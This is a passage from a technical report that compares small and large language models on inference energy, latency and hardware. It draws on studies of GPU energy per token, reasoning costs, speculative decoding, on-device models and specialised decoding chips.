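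Fine-tuning also uses energy, but not much. Belcak and colleagues say it takes a few GPU-hours, and five hours at 1,500 watts would use 7.5 kilowatt-hours. The BERT classifier uses about 17 watt-hours less than Flan-T5-XL per 1,000 queries, so it would recover that energy after about 450,000 queries. At the earlier break-even volume of 504,000 requests a month, that would take less than a month. This calculation uses the 139 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour implied by the results of the paper comparing the two models. The paper's text gives 297.6 grams, which would roughly double the number of queries needed.

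### Eighty-six open models with full batches

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested current models under the opposite conditions, with batches as full as the hardware allowed. Their October study covers 86 checkpoints (released sets of weights) with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters. Half are mixtures of experts. They ran the models on seven benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. Many of the models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can switch this on or off. Counting each setting as a separate configuration gave 134 in total.

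The models were sorted into three groups by the memory they need. The smallest models ran on a consumer card with 32 GB, the middle group on a workstation card with 96 GB, and the largest on a server with eight H100s. The middle group also ran on three other machines. The energy figures cover only the GPUs and only the steady part of each run.

In the main comparison, 61 of the 82 configurations used more energy than another configuration on the same hardware that scored at least as well. These 61 used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the lowest-energy such alternative, depending on the hardware group. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning scored 77.6 points and used about 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning, which scored 79.5.

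The number of active parameters was a weak guide to energy use. Yang and Armour report rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.52, where 1 means ordering the models by size also orders them by energy, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The number of tokens a model wrote was a better guide, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, but ordering models by it still put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order. Total energy is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and these two factors were almost unrelated. Excluding the highest and lowest tenths of values, the number of tokens varied 6- to 14-fold and the energy per token 3- to 10-fold.

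Energy per token can differ greatly between models that generate equally long answers. On the consumer card, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B generated almost the same number of tokens, but Gemma 3 12B used 23 times as much energy. It has 12 billion parameters and Gemma 4 E2B has 5 billion, 2 billion of them effective, so the difference in energy is much larger than the difference in size. At 16 bits per parameter, Gemma 3 12B's weights take up about 24 of the card's 32 GB. That leaves little memory for the caches of other requests, which may explain much of the difference in energy.

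These results contradict the rule that the smaller of two equally good models uses less energy. A smaller model usually uses less energy per token, but it may write more tokens, and for current models the extra tokens often more than cancel the saving. A company that chooses the smallest model with an acceptable score could use several times as much energy as necessary. To avoid this, it has to measure how much energy each model uses per answer on its own task.

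The correlations probably understate how much size matters in the choice most companies face. Each covers models within one hardware group, which excludes comparisons between, say, a 3-billion-parameter model on one card and a 300-billion-parameter model on eight. The benchmarks also don't limit the length of the output. When the answer is always a label or a short command, the number of tokens hardly varies, so the model that uses less energy per token also uses less per query.

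The study also does not test specialisation, because all the models were general ones as their developers released them. Its results do suggest that fine-tuning could save energy if it teaches a model to give the right answer without pages of reasoning. The company would then generate fewer tokens as well as use a smaller model.

Harder tasks widen the differences between models. Yang and Armour divided the energy of each benchmark run by the number of correct answers, a measure close to energy per finished task. On the competition mathematics problems, 29 configurations got at least 80% right, using between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the least. It has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active, and ran on one card. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, used the most and ran on eight cards, so part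 of the 33-fold difference comes from the hardware.

Companies can gain from replacing a small model with its successor. Among models of the same family and size, new versions without reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the old ones while using about the same energy. New versions with reasoning scored slightly lower and used 6% less energy. The study found no overall trend towards less energy per point scored, though it covers few models released before mid-2025.

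### The energy cost of reasoning

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Yang and Armour compared 44 configurations with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights and hardware the same. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in eight of the 44 configurations.

The benefit of reasoning depended on the model family. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and Z.ai's GLM models 12.0, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. The study's limits on output length account for part of the losses. The study counted an answer as wrong if it was cut off before its conclusion, and 17% of answers reached the limit with reasoning on, compared with 3% with reasoning off. In the four Qwen configurations that lost most, the limit cut off between 25% and 62% of answers.

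Yang and Armour recovered some of these points by raising the limit above 32,000 tokens for four models. Scores in competition mathematics rose by 7 to 25 points and energy use by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. In long answers, energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last 8,000 tokens as in the first 8,000. The growing caches fill the memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch, but the GPU draws almost as much power as before.

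Reasoning can cancel the energy saving from a small model. Suppose a small model uses a third as much energy as a large one when both answer directly. If the small model needs reasoning to match the large model's score, and reasoning multiplies its energy use by 3.7, it uses 3.7 / 3 = 1.2 times as much energy as the large model answering directly. Small models are especially likely to need reasoning, since the models that scored lowest without it tended to gain the most from it. In all three hardware groups, the highest-scoring model used reasoning, but a model without reasoning scored within five points of it using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

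*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a University of Michigan study of 46 models, gives a much larger factor for reasoning. Models used 4,625 joules per response when solving graduate-level science questions with reasoning, 25 times the 184 joules used in ordinary conversation without it. Because the tasks differ as well as the reasoning setting, this comparison shows how much more energy hard problems use, but it can't replace the factor of 3.7.

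The study traces the difference in one model, Qwen 3 32B, on a single B200 card.

| | Conversation, no reasoning | Science questions, reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Joules per token at that batch | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

The same model used 23 times as much energy per response when it reasoned about hard questions as when it held a conversation without reasoning. This difference is larger than most companies could hope to achieve by changing the model's size. When reasoning, the model wrote 11 times as many tokens, and each took twice as much energy. About half of the increase per token remained when both tasks ran in batches of 128, because long answers need more reading from the cache. The rest came from running the reasoning task in smaller batches.

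### Batches, number formats and hardware

Published measurements of the same model can differ because researchers use different batch sizes. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Yang and Armour reran seven configurations on the eight-H100 server with one request at a time. Energy per token rose by a factor of 6.6 on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. The server produced tokens at about an eleventh of the rate, but its power fell by only a third.

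These penalties are smaller than the 55-fold difference calculated earlier for Llama 3 8B because the seven configurations were larger models giving long answers, so even their full batches held fewer requests. The penalties are still larger than the effect of model size in the same test. When serving one request at a time, a mixture of experts with 12 billion active parameters used 9.8 joules per token and a dense model with 70 billion parameters used 33, a factor of 3.4. This supports the earlier calculation, in which a small model serving one request at a time used more energy per token than a large one with a full batch. Using worked estimates, Adolf (2026) likewise concludes in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that a model run on a desktop or laptop usually needs more energy per token than one in a data centre.

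Energy use also depends on the ratio of active to total parameters. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Qwen 3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, used less than a third as much energy per token as the dense Qwen 3 32B. The largest mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active, used more than the dense model because it had to run on more GPUs.

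Memory was also the limit in a test of gpt-oss-120b. One H100 could hold a batch of only 64 requests, while two could hold 2,048. At their best settings, the two cards used 68% less energy per token than the single card. This agrees with the earlier calculation for Llama 3 70B, in which adding a second card more than quadrupled the tokens produced per card. Comparing a small model with a large one run on too little hardware will therefore overestimate what the small model saves.

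Storing the weights in 8 bits (a format called FP8) instead of 16 saves energy in large batches. Yang and Armour compared 28 models that developers had released in both formats. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, and their scores differed by a median of 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The saving was 31% on the workstation card, 21% on the server and 16% on the consumer card.

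The 8-bit format can use more energy in small batches. Converting numbers between formats adds operations, and a small batch involves too little arithmetic for the faster 8-bit circuits to offset them. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 requests, by a median of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256, it saved a median of 11%. A company with little traffic should therefore measure energy use before assuming that a compressed model saves energy.

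The configurations in the middle group ranked in almost the same order of energy efficiency on all four machines, with a rank correlation of 0.99, even though their energy use ranged from about half to just over twice that on the workstation card. A company can therefore compare models on one card and expect the same order on another, as long as both run with full batches.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of such a machine. Yang and Armour give second-hand prices of about $24,000 to $34,000 for hardware that matches the output of one workstation card. Running it continuously costs $500 to $1,700 a year in electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. These figures exclude the host computer and cooling, but halving electricity use would save a company at most a few hundred dollars a year per card, far less than it would save by buying one fewer card.

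### From the processor to the data centre

The studies by Yang and Armour and by the Michigan group count only the energy used by GPUs, but a company's footprint also includes everything around them. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the whole service behind Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours.

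To obtain this figure, Google identified all the models that serve the assistant, including small ones that classify prompts, rank answers or route requests. It then measured power at the supply units of the machines assigned to those models and multiplied it by the time they were assigned. The total covers the AI processors, the host machines' ordinary processors and memory, and idle machines kept in reserve for busy periods or failures. Google multiplied the result by about 1.1 to account for cooling and power conversion. It left out training, users' devices and the internet connection.

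Counting only active processors, as many earlier studies do, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The full figure is 2.4 times as high, and Google says the narrower method "substantially underestimates the real operational footprint". Yang and Armour derive a factor of 1.7 from the same paper, apparently because they start from the energy the processors used in production, where they were not fully utilised. By either factor, GPU measurements leave out a large share of the total.

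The measurement boundary can also change which of two machines appears to use less energy. Yang and Armour tested NVIDIA's GB10, a low-power desktop machine. Its GPU alone used 0.61 times as much energy as the workstation card for the same work, but its whole chip package used 1.03 times as much. The second comparison is fairer because the workstation card's figure already includes its memory.

The measurement method can affect reported energy per query as much as the choice of model does. Elsworth and colleagues found two benchmark results for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, that differed by a factor of six, at about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B differ by a similar factor in many measurements, so a company can learn almost nothing by comparing a small model from one study with a large model from another.

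Other figures for chatbots are similar, though they cover different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025 without explaining how OpenAI had measured it. According to IntuitionLabs, the 2026 journal version of *Energy Use of AI Inference* gives Microsoft's estimate as 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query and 3.91 for a long response with reasoning. Epoch AI now gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

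| Source | What the figure counts | Watt-hours per response |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Do the Joules Go?*, conversation | GPUs only, best settings | 0.05 |
| *Where Do the Joules Go?*, science with reasoning | GPUs only, best settings | 1.3 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow method | Active AI processors | 0.10 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full method | Whole service, with idle machines and cooling | 0.24 |
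| Altman | Not stated | 0.34 |
| Microsoft, typical query | Estimate with data-centre overhead | 0.31 |
| Epoch AI, 100-word message | Includes a share of development | 0.6 |

The Google figure is a median, so half of all prompts took more than 0.24 watt-hours, and long answers with reasoning may have taken many times as much. The figure also becomes outdated quickly, as Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year before the measurement.

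The figure for a median Gemini prompt still gives a rough standard for a company that runs its own model. In Patil's test, an H100 served Llama 3.1 8B at one request a second. If the card and its share of the server draw between 700 and 1,500 watts, each request takes 0.19 to 0.42 watt-hours, about as much as a median Gemini prompt. At 25 requests a second and 1,500 watts, each request takes only 0.017 watt-hours. Although the requests aren't the same as Gemini's, the comparison shows that a small model can lose its whole energy advantage when its card is nearly idle.

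Newer disclosures from the large providers are hard to find. Earth911, an environmental news site, reported around March 2026 that only OpenAI and Google had published energy per query, and that Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft's Copilot had not. Adolf, writing at the end of October, still relied on the two figures from 2025. Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that the providers' disclosures use different boundaries, workloads and units. Neither OpenAI's figure nor Google's separates small models from large ones, so they can't show how much energy a customer saves by choosing a provider's cheapest model.

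In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group launched a method called CLEER to fill this gap. It measures open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and estimates the closed model's energy per token from theirs. The group's *CLEER Dashboard* draws on more than 2,400 test runs and includes idle capacity and cooling. However, it assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its comparisons leave out differences in output length, which Yang and Armour found to be a major cause of differences in energy use. Customers can correct for this by multiplying each model's energy per token by the number of tokens it uses on their own task.

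### The estimate of a 27.8% saving

da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimated how much energy the world would save if people chose smaller models. Their answer is 27.8% of the energy used to run AI models, or 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025, about the annual output of five nuclear reactors. They reached it in five steps.

The researchers first selected the kinds of task that account for about 97% of downloads from Hugging Face, including text generation, classification and translation, speech recognition, image processing and time-series forecasting. For each task, they then took a public benchmark and picked two models. One had the highest score. The other, the "energy-efficient" model, had the highest score per parameter among those within 5% of the best. For four tasks, no model came within 5%, so they accepted a larger loss, of up to 18.2%.

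Next, they measured the energy of both models on an NVIDIA A40 card where the models could run on it. To estimate the energy of all other models, they fitted a power law for each task:

energy = constant × parameters^a

The exponent a had a median of 0.59, so a model with ten times as many parameters used about four times as much energy. Fourth, they estimated how much people use each model, using monthly downloads for open models and monthly website visits for closed ones. Finally, they assumed that everyone using a model larger than the efficient one switches to it, and averaged the savings across tasks, weighted by downloads.

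Some individual comparisons support the case for small models well. In English-to-German translation, Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 32.1, and the version with 738 million scored 32.0. The larger model used 442 joules to translate one sentence, and the smaller used 111. The smaller model was nearly as accurate with about a fifteenth of the parameters and a quarter of the energy.

The worldwide result depends on much weaker data. Downloads measure how often people copy a model, which may have little to do with how often they use it. A company may download a model once and send it a million queries a day, while automated tests that download the same small model on every run would inflate its count. Website visits have a similar problem, because one visit can include many queries, and programs that use a model through an API never visit the site.

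The average also weights each task by its downloads, but energy savings should be weighted by energy use. Suppose classification has 90 of 100 downloads and image generation has the other 10, but each use of an image model takes 20 times as much energy. If smaller models would save 10% on classification and 80% on images, the average weighted by downloads is 17%, while the true saving is 58%. With other numbers the error could go the other way, so the published 27.8% may be too low or too high.

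The estimate includes many tasks that don't involve language models. Savings ranged from 1% to 98% across all tasks, and were above 80% for time-series forecasting and speech recognition, where popular models are much larger than the efficient ones. An average over such different tasks is of little use to a company that wants to replace a large language model.

The power law is also a weak point for language models. It assigns the same energy to all models of a given size on a task, but Yang and Armour found only a weak link between size and energy among models whose output length was not limited. The measurements for text generation used a request for a 50-token story, which leaves out long answers and reasoning. They also came from one card running individual requests, while large providers serve many requests at once. The largest text model, with 73 billion parameters, was too big for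 the card, so its energy is an estimate from the fitted curve. The parameter counts of closed models are also outside estimates.

The study allows the efficient model to score up to 5% lower, and in a few tasks more, so accuracy is not matched. Average quality, as the study measures it, would still rise by 4%, because many people use old models that are larger and worse than the efficient ones. This suggests that some of the saving would come from replacing outdated models rather than from accepting smaller ones. Da Silva Barros and colleagues also calculate that energy use would rise by 111% if everyone switched to the highest-scoring model. Both scenarios hold the number of queries fixed, so they leave out any extra use that cheaper or better models would attract.

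## Measurements of latency and hardware needs

A model that uses less energy doesn't always answer sooner, because part of a user's wait has nothing to do with the model. For a request to a server:

wait = network + queue + prompt tokens / prefill speed + output tokens / decode speed

Prefill and decode both speed up as the model shrinks, though often less than proportionally. Model size does not affect network delay, and it affects the queue only indirectly. A card that finishes requests sooner can take more traffic before a queue forms, and an operator can get the same effect by adding cards.

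Epoch AI measured the time to first token of hosted GPT and Claude models with reasoning switched off. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, one at a time, and asked for a one-word answer. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 fit a fixed delay of 0.47 seconds plus 0.13 seconds for every 10,000 prompt tokens. If the same line holds for shorter prompts, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 0.48 seconds, nearly all of it the fixed delay. That delay includes the network, routing and any queue, so a smaller model from the same provider would probably not shorten it much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol have similar fixed delays, 0.65 and 0.59 seconds, but at a context of 100,000 tokens, another 10,000 tokens add 0.07 seconds for Terra and 0.14 seconds for Sol.

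### Two worked cases

Suppose the shop whose software sorts customers' messages by department uses a large hosted model that takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second. The software waits 3.5 seconds if the model explains its choice in a 150-token paragraph, but only 0.5 seconds if it returns a one-token label. An 8-billion-parameter classifier on the shop's own H100 takes about 0.01 seconds for a 500-token message, plus perhaps 0.05 seconds for the network. Replacing the paragraph with the small classifier therefore saves about 3.4 seconds, but 3 of those come from the shorter output, which the large model could also provide. Most of the remaining saving comes from having a nearer server and no queue.

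A large model can finish sooner than a small one that has to reason first to reach the required accuracy. Suppose the small model writes 3,000 tokens at 300 a second, which takes 10 seconds. A large model that answers directly in 150 tokens at 50 a second takes 3 seconds. To match that, the small model would have to finish within 900 tokens or write 1,000 a second. The gap is even larger for a person reading the output as it appears. If the small model's answer is the last 150 of its 3,000 tokens, the reader waits 9.5 seconds for it to start, while the large model's answer starts almost at once.

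### Measured delays of hosted models

Artificial Analysis now ranks models by time to first answer token, which includes any reasoning. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes tests every six hours from a Google data centre in the central United States, under concurrent load and with prompts of up to about 100,000 tokens. In early December 2026, its *Comparison of Models* ranked two models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Tiny Aya Global and Phi-4 Multimodal, at the top. The table compares them with larger models, including two that NVIDIA timed for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a report on its own small model for voice agents.

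| Hosted model | Seconds to first token | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 0.22 | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.64 | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 2.27 | Artificial Analysis, method used before 3 November |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.34 | Epoch AI, 50,000-token prompt, one request at a time |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.45 | NVIDIA, prompt of about 3,000 tokens |
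| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.00 | NVIDIA, prompt of about 3,000 tokens |

The small models start responding sooner, but the rows come from different tests, and the providers choose the hardware. Epoch AI's fit for the older Sonnet 5 gives about 0.5 seconds for a 3,000-token prompt, so prefill can't explain the 3 seconds NVIDIA reports for Sonnet 5.5. The extra delay might come from reasoning before the answer or from a busier service. NVIDIA's model also scores lower on the six tests behind its comparison. Its 16-bit version averages 69.7 with reasoning and 64.0 without, compared with 76.2 for Sonnet 5.5 and 77.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

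A model that starts responding quickly may still take a long time to finish a task. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort first by time per task, at half a minute, followed by GPT-6.1 Terra at one and a half minutes. Luna with reasoning switched off ranks below both.

Artificial Analysis publishes averages of medians, which hide the slowest requests. On Patil's overloaded card, one request in a hundred waited 7.4 seconds or more for its first token, so a small model can start responding later than a large hosted one. Epoch AI's data give only a rough idea of the spread for large models. The results for Claude Opus 5 scattered around the fitted line by about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for Sonnet 5.

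### Uses with a time limit

Some products fail if the answer is late. People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, and developers of voice assistants commonly aim to start a reply within a second, including the time to recognise and produce speech. A code completion has to appear within a few tenths of a second, before the programmer types past it. Search engines typically allow one or two tenths of a second to rank results, and fraud checks on card payments take about a tenth of a second. These are customary engineering targets, and each company sets its own.

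A hosted model with a fixed delay of half a second misses the targets for ranking and fraud checks, whatever its size. At the rates assumed earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model on a nearby H100 would read a 500-token transaction record in 0.07 seconds, and an 8-billion-parameter model would take 0.008 seconds. The larger model is just fast enough for a fraud check if no queue forms. Search ranking is one of the clearest cases for a very small model, because the model has to read every candidate. For 100 results of 500 tokens each, the 8-billion-parameter model would need 0.8 seconds on one card, while a model with half a billion parameters would need 0.05 seconds.

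*Mobile AI Factory* (2026) sets limits for individual phone apps. A keyboard for learners of English may use at most 300 megabytes of memory and must generate at least 29 tokens a second, while a voice command that adds a calendar entry needs at least 57 tokens a second. The paper classes these limits as moderate because 30–60% of the configurations on a given phone meet them, so the limits reflect what phones can do more than how long users will wait.

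### Decode speed on a single card

The earlier calculation from memory bandwidth implied that a model with a sixteenth of the parameters would decode a lone request 16 times as fast. Measurements on a current GPU show a much smaller gain. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, the report on the Exstill chip, timed seven models on an NVIDIA B300 in October. Qwen2.5-0.5B was only about three times as fast as Llama 3.1 8B. At 16 bits per parameter, with 1,000 tokens of prompt and one user, the times roughly fit:

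milliseconds per token = 1.1 + 0.17 × gigabytes of weights

The fixed 1.1 milliseconds probably comes from software overhead and from launching many small operations one after another. It makes up less than a third of the time per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, but most of it for a half-billion-parameter model. Shrinking a model below about 2 billion parameters therefore gains little speed on such a card. According to a SemiAnalysis benchmark that the report cites, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters, takes about 1.9 milliseconds per token on an NVIDIA GB200 system. That is faster than the 3.85 milliseconds the dense 8-billion-parameter model took on the B300.

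Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, the company developing the chip, and benefit if GPUs look slow. They ran the common serving software vLLM without special tuning, and say that tuning could remove part of the fixed overhead.

### Phones and laptops

A model on the user's own device avoids network delay and waiting behind other customers' requests, but it must fit in the device's memory. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 16.4 GB with 16 bits per parameter and 8.2 GB with 8 bits. The 4-billion version takes half as much. A basic iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory, shared by everything it runs, a Google Pixel 9 has 12 GB, and many laptops have 16 or 32 GB. An ordinary phone can therefore hold a 4-billion-parameter model only in compressed form, while a laptop can hold an 8-billion one.

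Very small models run fast on recent devices. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports a speed of 466 tokens a second for its 0.3-billion-parameter model on an iPad Pro M5. On the Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 phone processor, the model processes 3,403 prompt tokens a second on the GPU and generates 251 tokens a second on the CPU. At the GPU speed, processing a 3,000-token prompt takes 0.9 seconds, which is longer than the fixed delay of Sonnet 5.

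Phones slow down as they heat up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, compressed to 4 bits, on four devices. Each device answered the same 258-token prompt 20 times, with one-second pauses. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its speed within three answers and settled at about 24 tokens a second, while a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10 tokens a second. A laptop's NVIDIA RTX 4050 sustained 132 tokens a second on battery, and a Raspberry Pi with a small AI chip sustained 7 tokens a second while drawing less than 2 watts.

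At 24 tokens a second, the iPhone takes over 6 seconds to generate a 150-token reply, while the large hosted model in the worked case takes 3.5 seconds, including the delay before it starts. Even if the phone started instantly, it would be faster only for replies shorter than about 23 tokens. The first token took 2 seconds even on the laptop. Computation for such a short prompt should take a small fraction of that time, so software probably caused most of the delay.

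### The "Intelligence per Watt" study

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied how much of today's language model use could move to local models. They ran more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million chat and reasoning questions. They counted a chat answer as a success if a judging model rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

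The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions. This figure counts a question if any of the 20-odd models got it right, so it assumes a router that always picks a model that will answer correctly. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, got 71.3%. It counts as local because few of its parameters are active, but it needs a computer with about 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which have far fewer parameters in total, got 57.5% and 49.3%. The best single model of 2023 got 23.2%.

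Speed depended heavily on the device. Qwen3-4B, compressed to 4 bits, took 3.5 seconds per question on an Apple M4 Max desktop and 36.8 seconds on an iPhone 16 Pro, where it was also less accurate (38.0% against 44.5%). The phone still scored seven times higher on intelligence per watt, because that measure divides accuracy by power rather than energy and so does not account for response time. Multiplying power by time gives about 350 joules per question on the phone and 840 on the desktop, or 2.4 times as much.

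A later extension covers agents that work in several steps. The large open model MiniMax-M2.5 took 22.3 seconds per terminal task on the M4 Max and got 37.5% right, compared with 2.0 seconds and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. A capable desktop can therefore come close to a server on accuracy, but at about an eleventh of the speed.

Newer work weakens the claim that a large model can't run on a small device. Krause (2026), in *Millie 2*, ran a mixture-of-experts model with 177 billion parameters on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. The compressed weights occupy 56.3 GB of storage. Each token uses only about 6.7 billion parameters, so the software predicts which experts the next layer will need, fetches them while the current layer is computing, and favours experts already in memory. The phone generates 14.1 tokens a second, and Krause reports scores close to those of the original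 model. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) does something similar with a model of about 750 billion parameters on a 24 GB laptop. It processes prompts slowly because a long prompt needs most of the experts, which the laptop has to read from disk.

Both systems use storage in place of memory, which makes them slower. They are better suited to someone who has private documents and can wait for answers than to a voice assistant, and they work only for models that use a small part of their weights at a time.

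### How speculative decoding speeds up a large model

A small model can also make a large one faster. In speculative decoding:

1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, say four.
2. The large model checks all four in a single pass, which takes little longer than writing one token while memory is the limit.
3. It accepts them in order until the first rejection, puts its own token there and discards the rest. If it accepts all four, it adds a fifth.
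4. The draft model continues from the new text.

The acceptance rule gives the output exactly the same distribution as the large model would produce without the draft. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the large model accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B, and the draft model picks A 80% of the time while the large model would pick it 60% of the time. The large model accepts A with probability 60/80, so A appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases. It always accepts B, which accounts for 20% of cases, and it outputs B after each rejected A, which adds another 20% and brings B to 40%.

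*When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) describes how the speed-up depends on three quantities: the chance a that the large model accepts a token, the number k of drafted tokens, and the time c for one draft step as a share of one large-model step. If each token has the same independent chance, then:

speed-up = (1 − a^(k+1)) / ((1 − a) × (1 + k × c))

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, each pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. Generation is 2.8 times as fast if the draft model takes a twentieth of the large model's time per token, but only 1.12 times as fast if it takes half. The technique therefore tends to help large models more, because it is easier to find a much faster draft model for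 them.

*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speed-up of almost fivefold for Llama 3.1 70B, with the biggest gains in small batches. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports a speed-up by a factor of at most 1.61 on a consumer machine, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model drafting for a 3-billion-parameter one. Three other plausible set-ups ran slower than without drafting. A purpose-built drafter can still speed up small models. NVIDIA reports a speed-up by a factor of 2.74 for its voice model when it serves one request at a time.

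If speculative decoding makes the large model in the worked case three times faster, it writes 150 tokens a second instead of 50, which is half the small model's rate instead of a sixth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several methods on vLLM and found that checking by the large model took most of the time and that real speed-ups fell well short of the theoretical limit. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, found that speed-ups often diminish as load rises. This is probably because an H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at a batch of about 300 tokens. If the large model checks five tokens per request, 60 requests reach that limit, and rejected tokens then take capacity from other users.

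### Chips built for fast decoding

GPUs decode slowly for one user because they fetch weights from separate memory chips. Several companies instead keep the weights on the processor. The table shows how long 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take at the published speeds.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | 3,000 tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300, one user | Qwen3-1.7B | 445 | 6.7 s | Measured by Exstill |
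| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 0.9 s | Measured by Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 0.18 s | Maker's figure |
| Exstill design, each of 12 users | Co-designed 1.7B model | 19,921 | 0.15 s | Estimate before manufacture |

NVIDIA gives the Groq result for a context of 100,000 tokens. On Groq hardware, a 31-billion-parameter model generates text nearly eight times as fast as a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the B300. A customer who rents the Groq hardware could therefore get a larger model and a shorter wait. Smaller models still save hardware, though, as Gemma 4 31B occupies at least 64 of the 256 chips in a Groq rack. StorageReview explains that ordinary GPUs still process the prompt in a combined system.

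Taalas builds one model permanently into its chip, so a new model requires a new chip. It also compresses the weights to 3 and 6 bits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that this compression reduces the 8-billion-parameter model to about the quality of a 1.7-billion-parameter one, though they compete with Taalas.

Exstill fixes the model's architecture in the chip but lets the customer load new weights, so one chip can serve different narrow jobs. The company designed a 1.7-billion-parameter model together with the chip, and trained versions of this model and a 4-billion-parameter one for drafting, safety checks, tool use and financial reasoning. It expects the chip to deliver each token 110 times faster than a B300 GPU serving the same 12 users, with 690 times less energy. These ratios exclude reading the prompt, and the report estimates that better GPU software would halve them. Exstill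 hasn't manufactured the chip, so its figures come from detailed circuit simulation.

If the chip works as planned, a small model could reason for 3,000 tokens before a large one had written ten, which would reverse the result of the second worked case. The report's own tests support task-specific training for draft models. When drafting for Qwen3-Next-80B, Exstill's 1.7-billion-parameter model yielded 4.18 tokens per check, against 3.32 for Qwen3-1.7B. The evidence that small models suit other narrow jobs is less direct, because the report doesn't compare them with a large general model. Its safety model comes within one point of the strongest open safety model, and its agent beats eight open models of similar size.

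## Controlled comparisons of accuracy on narrow tasks

The case for a small model depends on matched accuracy, but few of the studies of energy and speed checked for it.

### How to show a match

Suppose a company tests a small model and a large one on 500 messages each, and both get about 90% right. Sampling variation gives each score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 points. If the two scores come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is 1.34 × √2 = 1.9 points, and the 95% interval extends 3.7 points either way. The small model could therefore be more than three points worse without the test detecting it.

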